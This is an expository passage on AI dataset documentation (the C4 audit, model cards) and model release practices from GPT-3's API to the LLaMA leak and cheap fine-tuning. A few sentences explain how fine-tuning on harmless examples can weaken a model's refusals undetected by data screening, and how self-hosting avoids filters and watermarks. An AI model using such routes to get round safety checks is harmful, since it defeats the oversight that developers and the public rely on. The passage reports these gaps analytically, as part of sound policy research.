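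The second audit covered a far larger dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers had built by filtering one month's snapshot of the web and used to train a model called T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4's 365 million documents, which hold 156 billion tokens. The largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine-translated. C4 also contained material from tests used to evaluate language models. For tests that require a model to write text, such as a summary, between 2% and 25% of the correct answers appeared in C4 word for word.

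One filter had removed every page containing a word on a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual. According to Dodge and colleagues' totals, it removed 30 million documents and about a fifth of the text that had passed the other filters. The researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 excluded documents by topic, and only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science or law. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a program trained on tweets had assigned the dialects, but misclassification would not easily explain such a wide gap. Dodge and colleagues recommended against such word lists.

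The C4 audit is partial evidence against the idea that some datasets are too large to document later. A small team measured the sources, the leaked test answers and the effects of a filter in a corpus too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. Because of its size, they couldn't describe the people who wrote the text, and they left others to measure how much of the material was personal or copyrighted. Documentation after the fact can recover what a computer can count, but mostly not consent or the reasons for decisions that nobody wrote down.

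### Why defects spread from base models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the 2021 Stanford report that proposed an independent board for staged releases, explained that many derivative models share the same defects because a good base model suits so many tasks that developers build on only a few base models. For the same reason, one improvement to a base model can benefit everything developers later build on it.

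Dodge and colleagues followed one such chain from C4 to T5 and then to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that other researchers had fine-tuned from T5. They gave UnifiedQA 294,000 questions that each named people from two ethnic groups and asked, without giving any evidence, which of them had a good or bad quality, such as being a bad driver. Of the 15 groups, Jewish people were among those its answers favoured most, and Arab people among those they favoured least. C4 showed a similar difference. Of the positive and negative words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

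This is a correlation, and Dodge and colleagues said they hadn't shown a cause. UnifiedQA could have picked up some of the bias during fine-tuning. Testing for a cause would require changing the pretraining data and retraining the model, which few outsiders could afford. The result does fit the evidence from InstructGPT, where fine-tuning left two standard measures of social bias largely unchanged. The harm from an inherited defect also depends on how the model is used. A bias about ethnicity matters more in a program that screens job applicants than in one that sorts invoices. The argument therefore supports documenting a base model once, at the source, and testing it again for each use.

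### A clinic fills in a model card

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a base model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. It has 20,000 old messages that nurses have labelled, and it keeps 1,000 of them for testing. The base model's developer has published the weights and a short description, but no account of the pretraining data. The clinic tries to complete the nine sections of a model card.

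| Section | What the clinic can fill in | What only the base model's developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version, date, fine-tuning method | How the base model was trained |
| Intended use | Sorting messages for a nurse to check, not diagnosis | Uses the developer tested or advises against |
| Factors | Patients' age, sex and first language | Which groups and dialects the pretraining data covers |
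| Metrics | Share of urgent messages missed, share of false alarms | Nothing further |
| Evaluation data | The 1,000 test messages | Whether public tests leaked into the pretraining data |
| Training data | The other 19,000 messages and who labelled them | Sources, filters, licences and consent |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group of patients | Results of the developer's own tests |
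| Ethical considerations | Use of health records, what happens after a mistake | Personal data in pretraining, harms the developer tried to reduce |
| Caveats | Groups with too few test messages | Known faults of the base model |

The clinic can do the most important test itself. Suppose 100 of the test messages are urgent and the model misses 6. Grouped by the patient's first language, the misses are 2 of the 85 messages from native English speakers (about 2%) and 4 of the 15 from other patients (27%). With only 15 messages, the true miss rate for the second group could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, so the clinic should collect more before relying on the model.

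Finding the cause is harder. The clinic may have had too few such messages for fine-tuning, in which case more examples should help. Or the base model's developer may have filtered similar English out of the pretraining data, as happened with African American English in C4, in which case a different base model might be the better choice. The clinic can't tell which of these happened.

In 2018, Bender and Friedman imagined a similar failure, in which an American hospital shares a program that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The program performs badly there because a third-party component, trained only on edited American and British text, discards most local tweets as "not English". A data statement for that component would have warned both hospitals.

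The original model-card paper has the same gap. Its example card for the smile detector mentions that the developers pretrained the model to recognise faces, but the training-data section lists only the fine-tuning photographs. Two of the other proposals offered a remedy, though both depend on the original developer's cooperation. Bender and Friedman's appendix includes the statements for any older datasets that a new one draws on, and Arnold and colleagues wanted the supplier of each component to write its own FactSheet, which the maker of the final service would include.

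### Objections

Model cards suit a model with a single purpose, such as detecting smiles, better than a language model, which has no fixed use to declare. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. One had earlier built a model to detect empathy in text and could easily state its purpose, but saw no way to state one for a large language model. Another, who makes models for writing stories, found no good test of storytelling and left standard test scores off his model card.

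One reply, suggested by the clinic's table, is that much of what only the base model's developer can supply, such as data sources and filters, doesn't depend on how the model will be used. The clinic knows how it will use the model and can document that. This arrangement fails if each side leaves the work to the other. Tang and colleagues found that some developers wrote little about use and expected downstream users to take responsibility for the effects.

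Bender and Friedman estimated that writing a data statement takes no more than two or three hours once the information is available, though gathering it can take much longer. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes how a language model can save some of that time by extracting datasheet entries from what a dataset's creators have already written. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automation because they wanted creators to think about each question while they could still change course. Extraction also can't supply facts that nobody recorded. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that datasheets need only a few extra questions to cover security.

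Legal and commercial risks are harder to reduce. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had copyrighted material in his training data and feared legal trouble if he distributed it. Another worried that publishing a dataset would help competitors. Developers in this position often gave the size of a dataset but withheld the details, and a simpler form wouldn't change their reasons for doing so. Strict requirements also have a drawback. In another of Bender and Friedman's scenarios, a research association makes data statements compulsory, and the number of papers from under-represented regions falls because reviewers reject incomplete forms. Bender and Friedman recommended wide voluntary use before any standard was set, and mentoring for newcomers.

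Some developers doubt that anyone reads the cards. Two of those Tang and colleagues interviewed had put real effort into the sections on bias and limitations and heard almost nothing back. A third developer said his users preferred to ask questions on the chat service Discord. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they help explain why many developers leave such sections thin or empty. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so they do seem to influence users, though downloads don't show whether anyone read the warnings. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a further concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's decisions. A patient at the clinic will probably never see the model's card, but the clinic's staff still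 need it, and so would an investigator after a missed emergency.

The strongest objection is that developers describe their own work and nobody checks it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. Arnold and colleagues wanted standard metrics to stop suppliers from choosing flattering ones, and expected outside certification only where the stakes were highest. Commercial pressure has since made selective reporting more tempting. One developer asked Tang and colleagues why anyone would want to share their weaknesses, and another described competitors who published only the more lenient of two scores on the same test.

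*AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scorecard that gives a datasheet 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. A datasheet can earn the point even if the stated purpose is false. The same problem affects the longer system cards and legally required forms that came after datasheets.

A written claim at least gives an auditor something to test. Bandy and Vincent could correct the number of books reported for BookCorpus because its creators had published a count. They also needed the data, which they got through a security flaw. Dodge and colleagues could study C4 because Google had published the scripts for rebuilding it. When a developer releases neither the data nor a way to reconstruct it, outsiders can still test how the model behaves, but they can check very little of what its model card reports about the data.

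## Access through interfaces, licences and applications, 2020–2022

After GPT-2, developers looked for options between publishing a model and keeping it private. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, which ran on its own servers. Meta gave the weights of one model to researchers who applied for them, and a project led by Hugging Face published weights under a licence that prohibited certain uses. All three arrangements put conditions on access, but they differed greatly in what the developer could do if someone broke those conditions.

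### Renting out GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and announced an API, its first commercial product, the following month. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights: sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse by changing who had access. Shevlane, who interviewed OpenAI staff for his thesis, learned that the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool that let more employees experiment with large models. Staff then realised that it might sell, and that earning money would be good for relations with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019. Because OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to choose an API, it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision.

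New customers joined a waiting list for GPT-3. Once admitted, they could experiment with the model but needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

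Whether OpenAI would accept an application depended largely on how open-ended it was. OpenAI didn't want general chatbots, because an application that passed on any request would have given its users GPT-3 without OpenAI's rules. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer could build one without fine-tuning. The application adds each user's question to the end of a fixed template, which contains two sample mathematics questions with their answers and a question about a presidential election with a polite refusal. GPT-3 then tends to continue the pattern. OpenAI could check automatically that every query began with the approved template.

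After a launch, OpenAI's staff sometimes asked for a login and tried to misuse the application themselves, but most monitoring had to be automatic. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. Checking all of that by eye would have taken about 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), including one for political content. Quotas limited how much text each customer could generate. By default the API showed only the five most probable next tokens, which Shevlane takes to be a precaution against distillation. OpenAI could cut off rule-breakers' access without going to court because customers had no copy of the model.

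These controls worked best when the text itself was recognisably harmful. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. The game's makers added a filter at OpenAI's request. Some players complained about privacy and about false alarms, including one triggered by a mention of an "8-year-old laptop".

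In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, had no access to the API, so he found a doctoral student who would run his prompts. For about two weeks he posted roughly one GPT-3 article a day, letting readers believe that a person had written it. One reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. Porr eventually stopped of his own accord. OpenAI couldn't see the deception from its servers, because the articles were ordinary self-help and Porr deceived readers by posting them without a label.

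OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 by March 2022, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of outputs because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but a pilot study suggested that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI acknowledged that it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. It published no detailed statistics, and the number of people it caught cannot be used to estimate how many went undetected.

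OpenAI made the API easier to join as its confidence grew. In November 2021, it ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). It continued to review applications, and it banned all adult content because its system couldn't reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones. OpenAI had the means to enforce its rules, but it had a commercial reason to hesitate before banning a use it had previously allowed, since, as Shevlane notes, this would disrupt paying customers. In 2026, AI developers returned to vetting customers individually through trusted-customer programmes.

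### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Hosting also let OpenAI see how customers were adapting its models, which a developer who publishes weights cannot do. From December 2021, any API customer could upload a file of examples and have OpenAI fine-tune a custom version of GPT-3, which the customer used through the API without receiving its weights. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reports benefits from fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. One customer raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%. Keeper Tax, which finds tax deductions for freelancers, improved from 85% to 93% by adding about 500 examples a week. OpenAI chose these success stories for a product announcement, so they may not be typical.

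Fine-tuning soon cost very little. In August 2023 OpenAI charged $0.008 per thousand tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model, so training on a file of 100,000 tokens three times cost 3 × 100 × $0.008, or $2.40. OpenAI used two automatic moderation systems, one of them powered by GPT-4, to screen each customer's training data for examples that conflicted with its safety standards.

Screening of this kind can catch a file full of harmful answers. It is less useful when harmless examples weaken a model's refusals, because the file contains nothing objectionable. The host would have to test the fine-tuned model as well to detect the change. Customers also had to accept the host's timetable for retiring models. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would turn off the original GPT-3 base models the following January, and anyone who had built a product on them had to move to a replacement.

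### The case for structured access, and its costs

Shevlane called the general approach structured access and argued that it requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. Use controls do little on their own, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove them.

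Shevlane argues that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without knowing what is inside. Some developers who feared misuse had tried publishing only part of the information. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code needed to produce text from it, because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Shevlane concludes that no partial disclosure gives people enough knowledge for good uses without also enabling harmful ones. Because renting out the tool also lets the developer change the rules later, OpenAI could offer its largest model at once, whereas each step in the staged release of GPT-2 had been irreversible.

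A developer can also try to build controls into a model that runs on the user's computer. Researchers had designed models that fail if anyone changes their weights, and others that work well only with a secret key. Shevlane thought such methods were worth pursuing for products like self-driving cars, which can't rely on an internet connection. But he considered it much harder to control software on someone else's machine.

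Structured access leaves much of the power with the developer, which usually has a commercial interest. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and require developers to admit outside researchers. He also questions whether publishing weights distributes power, since it gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. People who already have power may gain the most, since employees, for example, can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor their employer.

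The reply about outside rules depended on institutions that nobody had set up for GPT-3. OpenAI wrote the rules, reviewed the applications and decided whom to cut off. Shevlane's point about collective control is good, but it leaves out the value of independence. A researcher who has the weights can study a model's internal workings, or publish an embarrassing result, without the company's permission.

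Few researchers had access at first. By September 2020 tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's academic programme, which began with very few participants and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Those admitted could test GPT-3's behaviour but couldn't inspect its weights. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer an analysis program to run on the model and receive only the results. He also proposed a shared hosting service for universities and small developers that couldn't afford to run their own. Both ideas would help with planned experiments, but the host would still decide which experiments to allow.

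### Open replications and conditional downloads

OpenAI's rules would become much less effective once somebody published an equivalent model. One employee told Shevlane that the cost of computing would protect GPT-3 for "a year, at best", but the protection lasted nearly two years.

Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, wanted GPT-3 to be public so that researchers with little money could study it before more dangerous models arrived. He became a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose research collective that set out to reproduce it. He said "five to 10 good engineers" could manage the engineering, but the group couldn't get enough computing power. Google lent it processors through a free research scheme, though not enough for a model of that size, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, then offered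 graphics processors in return for help testing its hardware, but a global chip shortage delayed the processors.

EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in the summer of 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. GPT-3 was almost nine times larger than GPT-NeoX-20B. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI by then, criticised Google for supplying computing power to the effort. In his view, Google was helping to create such models while avoiding responsibility for their release.

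In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a language model the same size as GPT-3. It published the logbook its engineers had kept during training and gave the weights to researchers who applied. Meta argued that restricted access to large models had held back research on their bias and toxicity. An application process lets a developer choose who receives a model, but not what they do with it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* calls this control unreliable because a recipient can send the weights to someone else, as happened in 2023 soon after Meta used an application process for LLaMA. The paper still counts the process as a barrier, since most people would first have to find a recipient willing to share the weights.

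BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, relied on its Responsible AI License to restrict how people used it. More than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project, led by Hugging Face, had developed the model in public, and anyone could download it. The owner had to enforce the licence, which meant discovering violations on other people's computers and then paying for legal action. Such a licence may influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does little to stop an anonymous user.

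Later that year Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, with a public demonstration. Critics pointed out that the model could generate disinformation, among other risks. Meta removed the demonstration within three days, which it could do because it controlled the website. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* treats the episode as an example of how testing by many people can reveal flaws.

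### How quickly models like GPT-3 spread

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread between organisations. DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but outside researchers waited 23 months for the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, OPT-175B. The public had a full-sized copy of GPT-2 after about six months. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" only if it was trained with at least as much computation as GPT-3 and used all its weights for every token. GPT-NeoX-20B did not qualify, but he studied it because its makers were trying to reproduce GPT-3.

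Cottier also estimated the effect of OpenAI publishing some things and withholding others. The table gives his best guesses, each with a range he thought 90% likely to contain the true value. "Settings" here means choices such as how much the weights change at each training step, which developers otherwise have to find by trial and error.

| Decision or obstacle | Estimated effect | Best guess | 90% range |
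|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published GPT-3's settings | Computation saved in replicating GPT-3 | 8% | 1–20% |
| OpenAI published GPT-3's settings | GPT-NeoX-20B finished sooner | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-3's training code | GPT-NeoX-20B delayed | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-3's training code | OPT-175B delayed | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| No suitable dataset was available | GPT-NeoX-20B delayed | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
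| Outsiders gained access to OPT-175B and BLOOM | Faster progress on practical tasks | Half a month | 0–2 months |

Cottier acknowledged that these figures rest on little hard evidence. For the 8% saving, he began with his own guess that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's computation. An industry researcher put it at perhaps 10%. Cottier gave that estimate three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, and then halved the result because developers could have borrowed settings from other published models.

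The estimates suggest that withholding code slowed volunteers much more than it slowed a large company. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code after a long delay would speed up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month, since they already had their own code. He therefore thought it was more important to change what leading developers disclosed about new methods than to prevent others from releasing older models.

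An API does not stop methods from spreading. The GPT-3 paper showed that a familiar design became far more capable when made much larger, and several companies soon built models of similar size. OpenAI employees told Shevlane that they had delayed the paper by some months and deliberately made it dull, partly from concern about where such research might lead. The API undid much of that effort in July 2020, when early users began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software and public interest surged.

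### Shared norms and a proposed review board

By the spring of 2022, Google and DeepMind were describing their largest models in papers without releasing them, OpenAI was selling hosted access, and EleutherAI and Meta were releasing weights. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued that developers shouldn't set release policies alone, because one unsafe release could harm many people and because each company was repeating the others' mistakes. They divided the decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. For example, a developer might give access first to trusted colleagues, then to approved applicants, and to the public only after the model had passed a safety test.

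Liang and colleagues proposed a review board to handle researchers' requests. A developer would first announce which models were available and what research it thought most urgent. A researcher would then submit two or three pages explaining the project, the kind of access it needed and how to manage the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer would make the final decision and could ignore the recommendation, but other people would be able to see that it had. Liang and colleagues hoped that common standards would gradually emerge from many such decisions.

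The board's only means of enforcement would have been publicity, but that would still have improved on some earlier consultations. When Salesforce released a language model called CTRL in 2019, its paper described a review by experts at the Partnership on AI, an organisation with many non-profit members. A staff member there told Shevlane that the partnership had not consulted those members. The partnership's employees had given Salesforce a list of questions to consider and had not recommended releasing the model. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

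In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, issued a joint statement that OpenAI published as *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They advised developers to ban harmful uses and enforce the ban with measures such as filters, monitoring and application review. They also advised developers to test their models, document known weaknesses, share what they learned about misuse, and treat the workers who review outputs with respect. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft commented in support. Percy Liang welcomed the statement but said that the legitimacy of the process also mattered and that more people from universities and civil society should take part.

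The statement included no deadlines, outside checks or penalties, so it relied on goodwill. Some usage rules had already spread through imitation. Shevlane found that Cohere's and AI21's rules were very similar to OpenAI's. In AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's charter.

### Degrees of release and practical access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face arranged the release options on a scale with six levels. It separates simple hosted access, such as a website where people type requests, from an API that other software can use. The last column of the table shows how much control a developer keeps at each level.

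| Level | Example | What the developer can still enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher | All use of the model |
| Staged | GPT-2 | Access to versions not yet released |
| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Filters, monitoring and withdrawal |
| API | GPT-3 | The same, plus review of applications |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B | Licence terms, if it can find and sue the violator |
| Fully open | GPT-J | Licence terms at most, and others can repeat the training |

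Some releases are hard to classify. Solaiman classed BLOOM as fully open, although Cottier noted that its complete training dataset was not available. After GPT-2, though, language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies kept most of their more powerful ones closed.

A model's place on the scale doesn't show who can use it. EleutherAI's users complained that even a version with 2.7 billion parameters was too large. Leahy estimated that running GPT-3 would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he agreed that an API was in some ways more open than a download. In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues distinguished availability from access. In their framework, access depends on resources, technical usability (such as a good interface), and whether the system is useful to a particular person, for instance because it works in their language.

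Hosting services make large open-weight models much more affordable. The processors needed to run the largest version of Llama 3.1 cost at least $200,000, but Solaiman and colleagues put the price of using it through an API at $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. Many people will therefore use even open-weight models on somebody else's servers. The company running those servers can filter requests and cut off customers, much as OpenAI did, but users with enough money and skill can avoid its rules by running the model themselves.

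Interfaces can make harmful uses easier as well as good ones. Solaiman and colleagues point to applications built on image generators that people, including minors, have used to make fake sexual images of others. The underlying models were already available, but the applications let people with no technical skill use them.

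## ChatGPT, the LLaMA leak and competition between developers, 2022–2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Like InstructGPT, it was trained on human preferences, and OpenAI kept its weights private. By spring 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Other large technology companies had built similar systems but mostly kept them from the public, and before ChatGPT this caution had done them little harm.

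### Faster reviews at Google and Microsoft

Chatbots put Google's $149 billion search business at risk, because people might ask them questions they would otherwise have typed into its search engine. Google had already built chatbots of its own. It announced Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, and by 2022 a small number of people could try a later one, LaMDA.

After ChatGPT appeared, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". The company's whole agenda changed in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). An earlier New York Times article, republished by Khaleej Times, describes an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" would push the staff who reviewed products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner.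 Development teams would find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for chatbot search, but for other products Google would try to curb toxic or misleading output rather than prevent it. Google also reported in the presentation that its tools for recognising hateful, sexual or violent text performed worse than OpenAI said its own did.

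Google's chatbot, Bard, went through this faster process. A Bloomberg investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for Google's AI principles, told a meeting that products would still need a score of 100% in areas such as child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness for a launch. One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would have led to a crash.

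In March 2023 two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking the release of Bard. People who spoke to The New York Times said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, republished by Communications Today). Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March as a limited experiment, with disclaimers and additional safeguards.

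The reporters had good evidence of pressure, including the presentation and a recording in which Gennai described Google's top lawyer telling executives that AI was "the company priority". Their evidence about the effect on safety was weaker. Gennai's 80% was a possible threshold, not Bard's score, and none of the articles compares how long reviews took before and after the code red. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others had long argued that public feedback would improve the technology faster.

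In the summer of 2022, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Staff had already warned in writing that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained worked with the Bing search team on its chatbot, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. They lost their jobs in mid-March. People involved in the work told The New York Times that ethics specialists couldn't find out what data OpenAI had used. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people had access to the training data and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Nadella's decision and the October reorganization both came before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused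 them, though it probably made Microsoft more eager to launch its chatbot.

Microsoft also spoke publicly about competition. Nadella hoped that Google would "come out and show that they can dance", Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. Inside the company, the executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. Google's later record doesn't support this. Bard came about six weeks after Microsoft's chatbot, and Google was still a leading competitor more than three years later. Nick Fox, a Google executive, thought that Google had to let a competitor go first because of its brand, according to Semafor's *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*. But in early 2023 many executives believed that a delay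 would do their companies serious harm.

Meta's employees felt the pressure too. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that some had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. But Meta's most important release that winter was a base model for researchers.

### LLaMA escapes Meta's control

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four base models, on 24 February 2023. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) calls this "publicly releasing" the model, but people had to apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case whether to grant access to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and its licence prohibited commercial use.

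The models were unusually capable for their size. A common rule for getting the most from a training budget recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained their models on far more, because a small model costs less to run once it is finished. They used 1 trillion tokens for each of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and 1.4 trillion for each of the 33- and 65-billion-parameter versions. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger, and it could run on a single graphics processor. The largest version took about 21 days to train on 2,048 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours.

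Touvron and colleagues also documented their data better than many developers. They used only publicly available material and listed each source's share. Recent snapshots of the web made up 67%, C4 made up 15%, and the rest came from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Readers of the C4 audit could therefore infer that the C4 portion of LLaMA's training text under-represented African American English.

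On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta didn't deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta sent takedown requests, and one copy disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but others stayed in circulation.

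### Alpaca, Vicuna and QLoRA

LLaMA could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Training it to do so required many examples of good answers, which OpenAI had paid contractors to write for InstructGPT. For *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford instead generated them with text-davinci-003, a model available through OpenAI's API. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, showed the model some of these and asked it to write more. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

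Meta had used about 82,000 processor-hours to pretrain the same LLaMA model, roughly 3,400 times the 24 used for fine-tuning. At the price Stanford paid, the pretraining would have cost up to about $340,000.

Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use because LLaMA's licence forbade it, OpenAI's terms didn't allow anyone to use its outputs to develop a competing model, and the team hadn't built adequate safety measures. They published the data and the training recipe, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. Their public demonstration used OpenAI's content filter and a watermark, a statistical pattern that helps others detect machine-written text. They acknowledged that anyone who trained their own copy could avoid both. They later closed the demonstration because of hosting costs and because the filter was inadequate.

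Two weeks later a team from several universities released Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training the version with 13 billion parameters took a day on eight processors and cost about $300, partly because the team rented spare capacity that the cloud provider could take back at any time. The team released the weights but had no plans to release the conversations, so outsiders couldn't examine the fine-tuning data.

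Most people still could not fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, because ordinary fine-tuning required more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or about 12 bytes per parameter. Adapters removed most of that requirement, but the frozen weights still took up 130 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits each. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to about 33 gigabytes by storing each weight in 4 bits.

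Four bits can represent only 16 values. The weights of a pretrained model cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so QLoRA places its values closer together near zero and further apart towards the extremes. Each value then stands for about the same number of weights. QLoRA also divides the weights into blocks of 64 and scales each block by its largest weight, so that one unusually large weight reduces precision only within its own block. Each block needs a 32-bit scaling number, which adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues compressed these numbers too, which reduced the addition to 0.127 bits per weight and saved about 3 gigabytes on the largest LLaMA. During training, the program converts weights back to 16 bits for each calculation and changes only the adapters.

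With this method, one professional graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory could fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours. On the MMLU test, models fine-tuned with 4-bit weights averaged 53.1%, compared with 53.0% for models fine-tuned with adapters at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues called their chatbots Guanaco. Unlike Alpaca and Vicuna, which copied an OpenAI model, they were trained on about 9,000 examples from a crowdsourced collection whose rules prohibited text from GPT models.

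The hardware needed for fine-tuning kept shrinking. By September 2023 *ModuLoRA* (2023) had reduced the weights to 2 bits each and fine-tuned the largest LLaMA in 21.8 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a high-end gaming card, though the test used short texts of 128 tokens. Developers still use QLoRA. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights take up about 18 gigabytes.

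### Style and ability in the copies

By May 2023 the results looked good enough for a leaked memo by a Google employee to argue that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over open models. The three projects had reported these results:

| Model | Training examples | Cost or time to train | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003 | Under $100, plus under $500 for the data | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 | The five student authors, who didn't know which model wrote each answer |
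| Vicuna, 13 billion | 70,000 ChatGPT conversations | About $300 | 92% of ChatGPT's total score on 80 questions | GPT-4 |
| Guanaco, 65 billion | About 9,000 crowdsourced examples | 24 hours on one processor | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the same questions | GPT-4 |

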